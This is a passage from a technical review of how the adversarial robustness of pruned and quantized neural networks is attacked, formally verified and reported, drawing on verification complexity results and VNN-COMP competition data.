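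Yang and colleagues also tested an 8-bit ResNet-20 from ATMC, a method that compresses networks while training them against attacks. Its average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.031 at σ = 0.25, compared with 0.432 for ARQ. They take this as evidence that robustness to known attacks brings little certified robustness. A simpler explanation is that the ATMC network could hardly classify noisy images, and smoothing cannot certify such a network even if it resists attacks well.

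### Certifying with fewer runs

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of runs directly, mostly without considering compression. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapts the number of runs to each picture, which made certification more than three times as fast and reduced the certified radius by at most 0.05.

Park, Joe-Wong and Chaudhari (2026), in *RRISE*, train a second network to predict the result of the vote. One run of this network replaces up to 10,000 noisy runs and changes certified accuracy by at most 0.84 points. It saves as much computation as its training used after about 100,000 pictures, which a busy camera could reach quickly, but a small device has to store the extra network.

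The largest reported speedup on small devices is 494 times, from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), which tested its method on a Raspberry Pi 4 and Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. The method runs the network once, uses the network's slopes to approximate how noise would change the scores, and samples from that approximation. The paper presents the results as formal guarantees, but the confidence bound in step 3 then covers only sampling errors, not errors in the approximation.

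This is harder for quantized networks because the zero slopes that make gradient attacks unreliable would also make noise seem harmless, and the certified radius could be far too large. Taking the slopes from a real-valued copy would avoid the zeros, but the certificate would then also need a bound on the difference between the copy and the network on the device.

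## How large a compressed network can be verified

The size limit depends on how the network was compressed. Real-valued verifiers can handle pruned networks with up to a few million parameters when every pixel may change. The largest 8-bit integer network in the exact verification studies described earlier had two hidden layers of 512 neurons, or about 670,000 weights. Random sampling works on much larger image classifiers, but it certifies a vote over noisy copies of the input rather than the network's prediction on the input itself.

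### Why guessing an input is enough

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, study the problem most verifiers address, which is whether some input to a network meets a given condition and produces an output that meets another. For robustness, the input condition is that the input lies in the box around a picture, and the output condition is that a particular wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. Both conditions are linear inequalities.

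A problem is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, some short hint lets a computer confirm it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a quantized network, the hint is the violating input itself:

1. Guess an input x.
2. Check that x lies in the box.
3. Run the network on x, with all its rounding and clamping.
4. Check whether the wrong class wins.

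An 8-bit MNIST image proposed as a counterexample takes 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits, and checking it takes about as long as classifying it. For a real-valued network, the usual certificate is the list of which ReLUs are on, because once these are fixed, a linear program can determine whether a counterexample with that pattern exists.

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. The standard example is deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A ReLU network can imitate such a formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

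- "Not a" becomes ReLU(1 − a).
- "At least one of these is true" becomes S − ReLU(S − 1), where S is the sum of the values.
- "All n clauses are true" becomes ReLU(T − (n − 1)), where T is the sum of the clauses' values.

Fractional inputs could give the formula the value 1 in this network even when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" cannot all be true, but a = b = ½ gives every clause the value 1. The construction therefore adds a check for each input, such as ½ − ReLU(½ − a) − ReLU(a − ½). For a between 0 and 1, this equals 0 only when a is 0 or 1. The output condition requires the formula's value to be 1 and every check to be 0.

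A method that always answered the verification question quickly could therefore also solve logical formulas quickly. The construction uses only very simple constants, so it still works after quantization as long as the number format can represent the integers up to n. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that the problem is NP-complete for both real-valued and quantized networks.

A network is robust if no violating input exists. A single violating image disproves robustness, but nobody knows of comparably short evidence that would confirm it whenever it holds.

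### Where the harder results come from

Henzinger and colleagues' proof of PSPACE-hardness is not a reason to expect robustness to be harder to verify for quantized networks, although an earlier section mentioned it as a reason to expect verification in general to be harder. Alsmann and colleagues point out that the result depends on two assumptions that have little to do with ordinary robustness checks.

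The conditions are bit-level formulas, which can require, for example, that the last bit of a score is 1. No set of linear inequalities can express that requirement. The bit width is also given separately from the network, as a binary number. Writing the number 1,000,000 takes 20 bits, but a single input value of that width takes a million bits. The guessed input can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem's description, and just writing it down takes too long.

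The table gives their results. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponentially long hints and checking times.

| Network | Linear conditions | Bit-level conditions |
|---|---|---|
| exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not covered |
| already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| bit width given separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
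| bit width given separately, floating-point with a fixed exponent size | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| bit width given separately, any floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The PSPACE method reads all the numbers one bit at a time, starting with the lowest, and stores little more than the carries and which ReLUs are on. The method fails for general floating-point numbers because adding two numbers with very different exponents means shifting one of them a long way, and it would have to store all the bits in between. Nobody knows yet whether the floating-point case is harder.

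The brief proof for linear conditions with a separate bit width relies on a theorem about exact linear programs. A network that rounds is not exactly linear, so the proof seems to have a gap for extremely wide formats. This doesn't affect 4-bit or 8-bit networks, whose inputs are always short.

Alsmann and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that sound verification of quantized networks is feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued solvers. Two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time in practice, and in the experiments described earlier, more cases remained undecided for 8-bit networks than for their real-valued originals.

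### Graph networks really are harder

The nodes of a graph neural network can also receive a summary of the whole graph, known as a global readout. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* considers questions such as whether a network classifies every power plant with over a thousand users as essential. This question covers graphs of every size, whereas an image network has a fixed number of inputs.

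The paper proves that finding a violating graph is NEXPTIME-complete for quantized networks with a readout. Without the readout, the problem is PSPACE-complete, according to earlier work the paper cites. NEXPTIME is provably larger than NP, so this difficulty doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

If the user limits the number of nodes, guessing a graph and running the network on it works again, and the problem is NP-complete. Without a limit, the smallest violating graph must sometimes be very large, because if every unsafe network had a reasonably small one, guessing it would put the unlimited problem in NP too. Checking all small graphs therefore cannot prove that a graph network is safe on large ones.

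The readout adds little overhead to running the network. On a set of protein networks, the paper's quantized models also kept nearly all of their accuracy down to 6 bits. The quantized networks are therefore practical to use, even though they are hard to verify.

### What the annual competition shows

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verifiers often do much better. One benchmark in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) consists of 100 random logical formulas encoded as ReLU networks, much as in the hardness proof. The formulas have up to 100 variables, so trying every combination of values could take 10³⁰ attempts. Four tools settled all 100 cases in 2026.

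The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 cases. On the 3,373 cases of its main track, α,β-CROWN produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, which together cover 94% of the cases, with one answer marked incorrect. Ladner and colleagues also report that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 46% of these cases with only a PGD attack followed by bound propagation without splitting.

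Vibecheck came second, settling 92% with no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Very little of this concerns compressed networks. Kaulen and colleagues describe only one of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 as having binarized networks, and none as having integer-quantized ones. The 2026 descriptions are similar, although some of the new benchmarks don't have a description yet.

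The binarized benchmark contains three networks that recognise German traffic signs, with 905,120 to 1,775,264 parameters. Two of them also have a few real-valued parameters. The benchmark uses three pictures per network and radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness steps. This makes 45 cases, each with a time limit of eight minutes.

| Year | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
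| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 |

No other tool appears in the results for either year. Totals on other benchmarks suggest the organisers draw new cases each year, so the fall from 43 to 36 doesn't mean α,β-CROWN got worse.

The lack of proofs is due more to the networks than to the verifiers. At most two of the 2025 cases and nine of the 2026 cases could be robust. The benchmark's description mentions no robust training, and the earlier attack results suggest that networks have little robustness without it. Jia and Rinard's verifier reached a verdict on every picture for a large binarized network, but they had trained that network to be easy to verify.

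The tools also differ greatly in how many counterexamples they found. This may be another case of gradient masking.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks. The lattice networks are artificial and have a special structure.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may change | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
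| lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| traffic signs, binarized | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG16, the largest network in the table, has no undecided cases, while the vision transformers have the most. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as they do, but some of its cases change only one pixel. In VGG16's first layer, one changed input value can affect at most 576 of 3.2 million neurons. The others keep a fixed value, so the verifier doesn't need to split them. The effect spreads in later layers, but it is still much smaller than when every pixel changes. A proof for one pixel also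 does not cover an attacker who can change all of them.

The transformников' cases allow every colour value to change by up to 1/255. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and combines them using attention, which multiplies activations by one another. These products are not piecewise linear, so fixing neurons as on or off doesn't make the problem linear. The benchmark's designers simplified the networks to two or three layers and removed pictures for which an attack succeeded or simple bounds could prove robustness. They also filtered the TinyImageNet cases, so none of these shares is a certified accuracy.

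The tool ACT proved all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is a poor test of soundness because it contains almost no cases with counterexamples. A tool that wrongly declared everything robust would score full marks. ACT also had ten answers marked incorrect on the main track.

In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 cases had both a reported proof and a counterexample. One of the two scoring methods in Kaulen and colleagues' competition report penalised NNV for 19 answers, while the other ranked it first. NNV's developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

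Networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs with more unstable neurons. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 96 of the benchmark's 120 cases and SuperSimple proved 28.

Size has a more direct effect when networks share a design and a training method. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train standard and wider versions of a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The time limit for α,β-CROWN was 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

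| ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy but might be more robust. If every timed-out picture were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. Timeouts alone used almost 35 days of computing across the six networks in the benchmark, including two for TinyImageNet. At this size, the time available often limits verification, so narrowing or pruning a network could raise its certified accuracy just by reducing timeouts.

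The competition may become more useful for compressed networks. Its specification language could previously describe properties of only one network at a time, but according to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version also allows properties that involve several. A future benchmark could therefore test whether a quantized network stays close to its original.

### Language models

None of the benchmarks described in either competition contains a language model that generates text. The closest is safeNLP, the sentence classifiers in the table above. It covers users asking a chatbot whether it is human and users asking it for medical advice, two situations in which a mistake could do harm.

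The language model Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into numbers. A small network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons uses 30 numbers per sentence to decide whether the sentence belongs to the class of interest. To build a test case, the designers alter the sentence's characters and words and have another language model rephrase it. They convert all these versions into numbers and find the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in that box.

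α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases in 2026, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the small network. A rephrasing that lands outside the box has no guarantee, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. The 61% of cases with a counterexample therefore doesn't mean that someone could fool the classifier with 61% of the sentences.

Verifying the language models themselves is a much larger problem. A model with 7 billion weights has about 10,000 times as many as the 8-bit network with two layers of 512 neurons. It also uses attention, which left α,β-CROWN undecided on more than a third of the cases for transformers with about 70,000 parameters. ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper cited by Ladner and colleagues, is a start on this problem from the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT. Its subtitle calls it a step towards a way to represent sets of values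 for verifying large GPT models.

The property to verify is also difficult to define. Changes to text do not form a box the way small changes to pixel values do. If an attacker may add 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions. Whether the model refuses a harmful request also depends on its whole answer, which it produces one token at a time, feeding each back in as input. A verifier could bound the score of the answer's first token, but a model can begin with a refusal and comply later.

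For now, developers have to measure a compressed language model's resistance to adversarial prompts by attacking it. As with image networks, they should search for attacks on the compressed model itself and also try those that work on the original.

A model badly damaged by compression may produce nonsense or refuse everything, which makes it look safer because it answers fewer harmful requests. The compressed model that Das and colleagues tested on yes-or-no questions failed in a similar way. The evaluation should therefore report how many harmless requests the model answers properly, alongside the share of harmful requests it answers.

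Small test sets can easily miss a real change. An experiment needs about 1,060 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 8%, if each model gets different requests. Giving both models the same requests usually reduces this number.

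## How attack results and certified bounds compare

Suppose a compressed network classifies 820 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack causes it to misclassify 120 of those, leaving 700. A verifier proves that the network is robust on 550 of the 700 and leaves 150 undecided. Accuracy under attack is 70%, certified accuracy is 55%, and the true robust accuracy on these images lies between the two. There is no reason to favor the midpoint, since anywhere from none to all of the 150 undecided images could be robust. The range for images in general is wider, about 52% to 73%, because these 1,000 are only a sample.

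### What the gap consists of

When an image is left undecided, the verifier has failed if the image is robust, and the attack has failed if it isn't. An attack fails because its search was too short or because rounding removed the gradients it follows. A verifier fails because its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time. With a complete verifier, these two causes are hard to separate, because loose bounds lead to more splits and so to timeouts.

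Running more attacks and giving the verifier more time can explain part of the gap. Suppose extra restarts break 30 of the 150 images, and a tenfold time limit lets the verifier prove 70 others robust. The range then shrinks to 62–67%. The original attack had missed at least 30 vulnerable images, and the original verifier run had failed to prove at least 70 robust ones. The remaining 50 could be vulnerable or robust.

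Pruning mostly affects the part of the gap that comes from the verifier, since attacks work about as well as before and proofs often become easier. Quantization can affect both this part and the part that comes from the attack. The binarized VGG-16 that Gupta and Ajanthan attacked kept 78.0% accuracy under ordinary PGD but almost none under PGD on rescaled scores, so using only the weaker attack would have added about 78 points to the gap. Bit width also changes solving time erratically, as QVIP's results on 6-bit and 8-bit networks showed.

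For the binarized traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition, the upper bound on robustness depended heavily on which tool searched for counterexamples. Based on the counterexamples that Ladner and colleagues list for each tool, at most 98% of the 45 cases could be robust using PyRAT's results, 51% using Vibecheck's and 20% using α,β-CROWN's. At least 35 of the 44 cases that PyRAT left unresolved were therefore not robust.

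### Figures for the same compressed network

The next table pairs upper and lower bounds for the same network at the same radius. The upper bound comes from attacks or from a verifier's counterexamples. Accuracies are in percent, and a step is one of 255 brightness levels.

| Source | Network | Compression | Radius | Upper bound | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | none | 2/255 | 68.6 | 1.5 | 67.1 |
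| Li and colleagues | same design | 97% pruned | 2/255 | 55.4 | 23.5 | 31.9 |
| Tjeng and colleagues | one hidden layer, MNIST | none | 0.1 | 85.6 | 69.2 | 16.4 |
| Tjeng and colleagues | same network | 80% of first layer pruned | 0.1 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 3.3 |
| Tjeng and colleagues | same network | 90% of first layer pruned | 0.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 | 0.8 |
| Lechner and colleagues | MNIST | 8 bits | 4 steps | 99.1 | 95.6 | 3.5 |
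| Huang and colleagues | two layers of 512, MNIST | 8 bits | 4 steps | 99 | 88 | 11 |
| Huang and colleagues | same network | 8 bits | 8 steps | 98 | 16 | 82 |
| Huang and colleagues | small convolutional, MNIST | 8 bits | 16 steps | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Jia and Rinard | convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1 bit, pruned | 8/255 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 0 |

The radius can affect the gap between attack results and certified bounds more than compression does. Doubling the radius on the 8-bit network with two layers of 512 widened the gap from 11 to 82 points, because the verifier stopped finding proofs while the search still found hardly any counterexamples. The two networks with no gap are the least robust in the table, so a small gap does not indicate robustness.

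For the binarized network in the last row, the solver determined whether every image was robust, so 22.6% is the network's true robust accuracy on the test set. If an attack gave a figure of 30%, the extra 7.4 points would all be images for which it missed existing adversarial examples. Such networks are therefore useful for testing attacks as well as verifiers.

Jia and Rinard also found that ordinary training on PGD-attacked images did not make binarized networks verifiably robust. They had to change how gradients pass through the network during training. This is probably because PGD misses many of the damaging inputs on such a network, so training never corrects the network's errors on them.

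Some published attack results and certified bounds can't be compared directly because they describe different networks and radii. For a VGG-16 with 99% of its weights removed by HYDRA, Sehwag and colleagues report 41.7% accuracy under attack and 54.4% certified accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so these figures would contradict each other if they described one network at one radius. The attack used a radius of 8/255 on an adversarially trained network, while the certificates are for a radius of 2/255 and cover a vote over noisy copies of each input by a network trained for randomized smoothing.

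Their certificates from bound propagation can't be paired with the attack results either. With 99% of its weights removed, their larger convolutional network had 39.4% certified accuracy at 2/255. The 2.3-point gap between this and 41.7% is meaningless, even though it looks excellent.

### When the two measures rank networks differently

The unpruned network from Li and colleagues has higher accuracy under attack than the pruned one (68.6% versus 55.4%) but lower certified accuracy (1.5% versus 23.5%). Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, and the pruned network's range falls inside the unpruned network's, so these results don't show which is more robust. Such reversals are likely whenever compression changes the difficulty of the proofs more than it changes robustness. Binarization can cause the opposite reversal, because a binarized network that gives a weak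 attack no useful gradients scores well under that attack and badly in certification.

The pruned network is still the better choice for someone who needs guarantees, since it has proofs for 23.5% of the images instead of 1.5%. If the goal is only to pick the network that is harder to fool, a strong attack is probably a better guide than certified bounds, at least for networks that aren't quantized. On the MNIST network that Wang and colleagues tested, a better verifier raised certified accuracy almost to the attack result, so the attack result had been close to the network's true robustness. Relying on attacks is much riskier for quantized networks, as the binarized VGG-16 shows.

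The measures can also agree unexpectedly. Sehwag and colleagues removed half of the weights from VGG-16 networks that had been trained in different ways. They chose separately for each measure which weights to keep, and did not retrain those weights.

| Training before pruning | Best accuracy under attack, 8/255 | Best certified accuracy by smoothing, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 43.5% | 53.0% |
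| adversarial | 51.4% | 63.6% |
| for randomized smoothing | 48.8% | 60.7% |

Adversarial training gave the best starting point on both measures, even the smoothing certificates that the third network was trained for. The ordinary network had 0% accuracy under attack before pruning, so its 43.5% afterward came entirely from the choice of which weights to keep. The two columns use different radii and different pruned networks, so only comparisons within a column are valid.

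### Counting the inputs that fail

A yes-or-no check cannot rank two networks that both fail it. Downing, Eiers and colleagues, in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, count the failures instead. Their tool VerQ2 computes

R = (number of inputs in the region that keep the correct class) / (number of all inputs in the region).

In the tests, every value is a multiple of 1/16 between −8 and 7.9375. An input scaled to lie between −1 and 1 can therefore take 33 values, and two such inputs have 1,089 combinations.

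VerQ2 goes through the network neuron by neuron. Each rounded sum can be at or below the lower clamping limit, at or above the upper one, or in between. The solver Z3 discards every case that no input can reach. At the last neuron, the remaining cases form a set of paths, each described by integer constraints. Z3 then finds a violating input on a path, adds a constraint that excludes it, and searches again until none are left. If time runs out, the violations found so far still give a valid upper bound on R.

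The method proved useful on two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. Downing and colleagues based the regions in this comparison on real patients' data. In the third row's region, two of the measurements could take any value.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | one of 60 neurons | two of 15 neurons |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 89.5% |
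| Wrong inputs in one region of 1,089 | 12 | 273 |
| Average R over 11 regions | 0.904 | 0.954 |
| Lowest R | 0.427 | 0.749 |

An ordinary verifier would report only that both networks fail in the region with 1,089 inputs. The counts show that A is far better there, but B is better on average and in the worst case. This region is B's worst (1 − 273/1,089 = 0.749), so judging the networks by this one patient would have given the wrong overall impression.

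In larger regions, counting can find rare failures that random testing would likely miss. VerQ2 found that exactly 374 inputs fail in one region of 2.95 billion, so random testing would need about 8 million draws on average to find one. It gave an exact answer in 119 of 160 tests, each limited to 30 minutes, and usually took about a minute or less. Trying every input would have taken an estimated 22 hours or more per test. The network was fully robust in 114 of those 119 tests.

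For the other 41 tests, VerQ2 gave only an upper bound on R. This bound was on average 0.056 higher than the one from Provero, which samples random inputs and gives bounds with a stated confidence. Listing violations one by one works well when there are few, but sampling is better when there are many. All these networks had at most 70 hidden neurons, so exact counting of this kind is still far from being usable on image classifiers.

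### How the range itself can be wrong

The range from 55% to 70% is valid only if both bounds apply to the program that runs on the device. If the 550 proofs are for the real-valued original but the device runs a quantized version, some of them may not hold. At the rates that Giacobbe and colleagues measured, about 534 would carry over at 8 bits and only about 400 at 6 bits, so the lower bound would be 53% or 40%. The upper bound can be wrong too. If the attack ran only on the original, the quantized network might resist some of the 120 successful attacks, and its robust accuracy could exceed 70%.

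The mistake would not show in the totals, because 55% is still below 70%. An error becomes visible only when someone compares the results image by image and finds an image with both a proof and a counterexample. Bugs in a verifier also show up only in this comparison, which misses them if no attack can find the counterexample.

This happened in the 2023 competition. The verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in the vision transformer benchmark, and no tool had a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found the proofs unsound because of a problem with an external solver. (ACT's perfect score in 2026 was on the same benchmark.)

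To catch such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with counterexamples that they had planted themselves. For each of 26 small networks, they picked ten random inputs and chose a point near a corner of the box around each one. Training then combined two aims:

- At the planted point, a wrong class should beat the correct one. The loss stops pushing once its lead reaches 0.01, because a larger lead would make the point easier to find.
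- Everywhere else, the network should resist attacks. The training uses attacked inputs from the last 300 rounds, since correcting only the newest ones tended to undo earlier corrections.

Of the 260 planted points, 206 survived both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. On those 206 inputs, accuracy under attack is 100% and true robust accuracy is zero. Nothing in ordinary training favors such networks, so most undecided images probably don't hide counterexamples like these. But the result proves that even a very long attack can miss every counterexample.

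A proof for any of the 206 inputs must be false. Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per input, and three verifiers produced false proofs.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh activations, vision transformers |
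| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none (no support for transformers) |
| PyRAT | 0 | none (no support for transformers) |

The first two tools compute their bounds with the same software library, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each small block of values with its mean. The library's code for this layer was correct only when neighbouring blocks didn't overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect that the fault in their tool lies in its connection to the optimizer Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

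Two tools have become good at finding planted counterexamples. The 2026 competition's version of the benchmark had 60 cases on two networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck 39, while PyRAT found 7. Five tools each proved 14 cases. NeuralSAT had eight answers marked incorrect and α,β-CROWN had one, but an answer can also be marked incorrect because its counterexample is missing or invalid. Agate, a new tool, received 955 incorrect marks on the main track, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

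Results labelled "verified" need checking too. SobolBox, another entrant, estimates a network's output range from samples and reports that a property holds if the estimate contains no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition scored 204 of them as correct, but they should not count towards certified accuracy.

A lasting remedy would be for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal for the competition. Passing SoundnessBench is useful evidence that a verifier is sound for real-valued networks, but the benchmark includes no compressed networks, so it doesn't test code for rounding and clamping. For a small integer network with few possible inputs, developers can test an integer verifier against the true answer, found by running every input, as in VerQ2's comparison.

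### What to report

Readers can compare figures from two studies only if they can tell what each figure bounds. The table shows how to record enough information for this, using the invented network from the start of this section.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Network | 80% of weights pruned, 8-bit weights and activations, certified training |
| Inputs | 1,000 named CIFAR-10 test images, each colour value changed by up to 2/255 |
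| Accuracy without attack | 820 correct |
| Attack | PGD with straight-through gradients, 200 steps, 20 restarts, then Square Attack; successes counted on the integer program |
| Attack result | 120 broken, 700 survived |
| Verifier | name, version and settings; models the device's integer arithmetic; 10 minutes per image on a named processor |
| Verifier result | 550 proofs, 140 timeouts, 10 crashes |
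| Consistency | no image with both a proof and a counterexample |
| Original network | the same entries, at the same radius and on the same images |

Timeouts and counterexamples need separate counts, which Le and Cao's study of pruning ratios, for example, does not give.

The most useful addition is a file listing the result for each image and all the counterexamples found. Other researchers can then rerun the counterexamples on the deployed program and try a stronger attack or a newer verifier on the 150 undecided images. They can also compare the results with those of the original network image by image, as described earlier, which may establish a ranking when the totals cannot.
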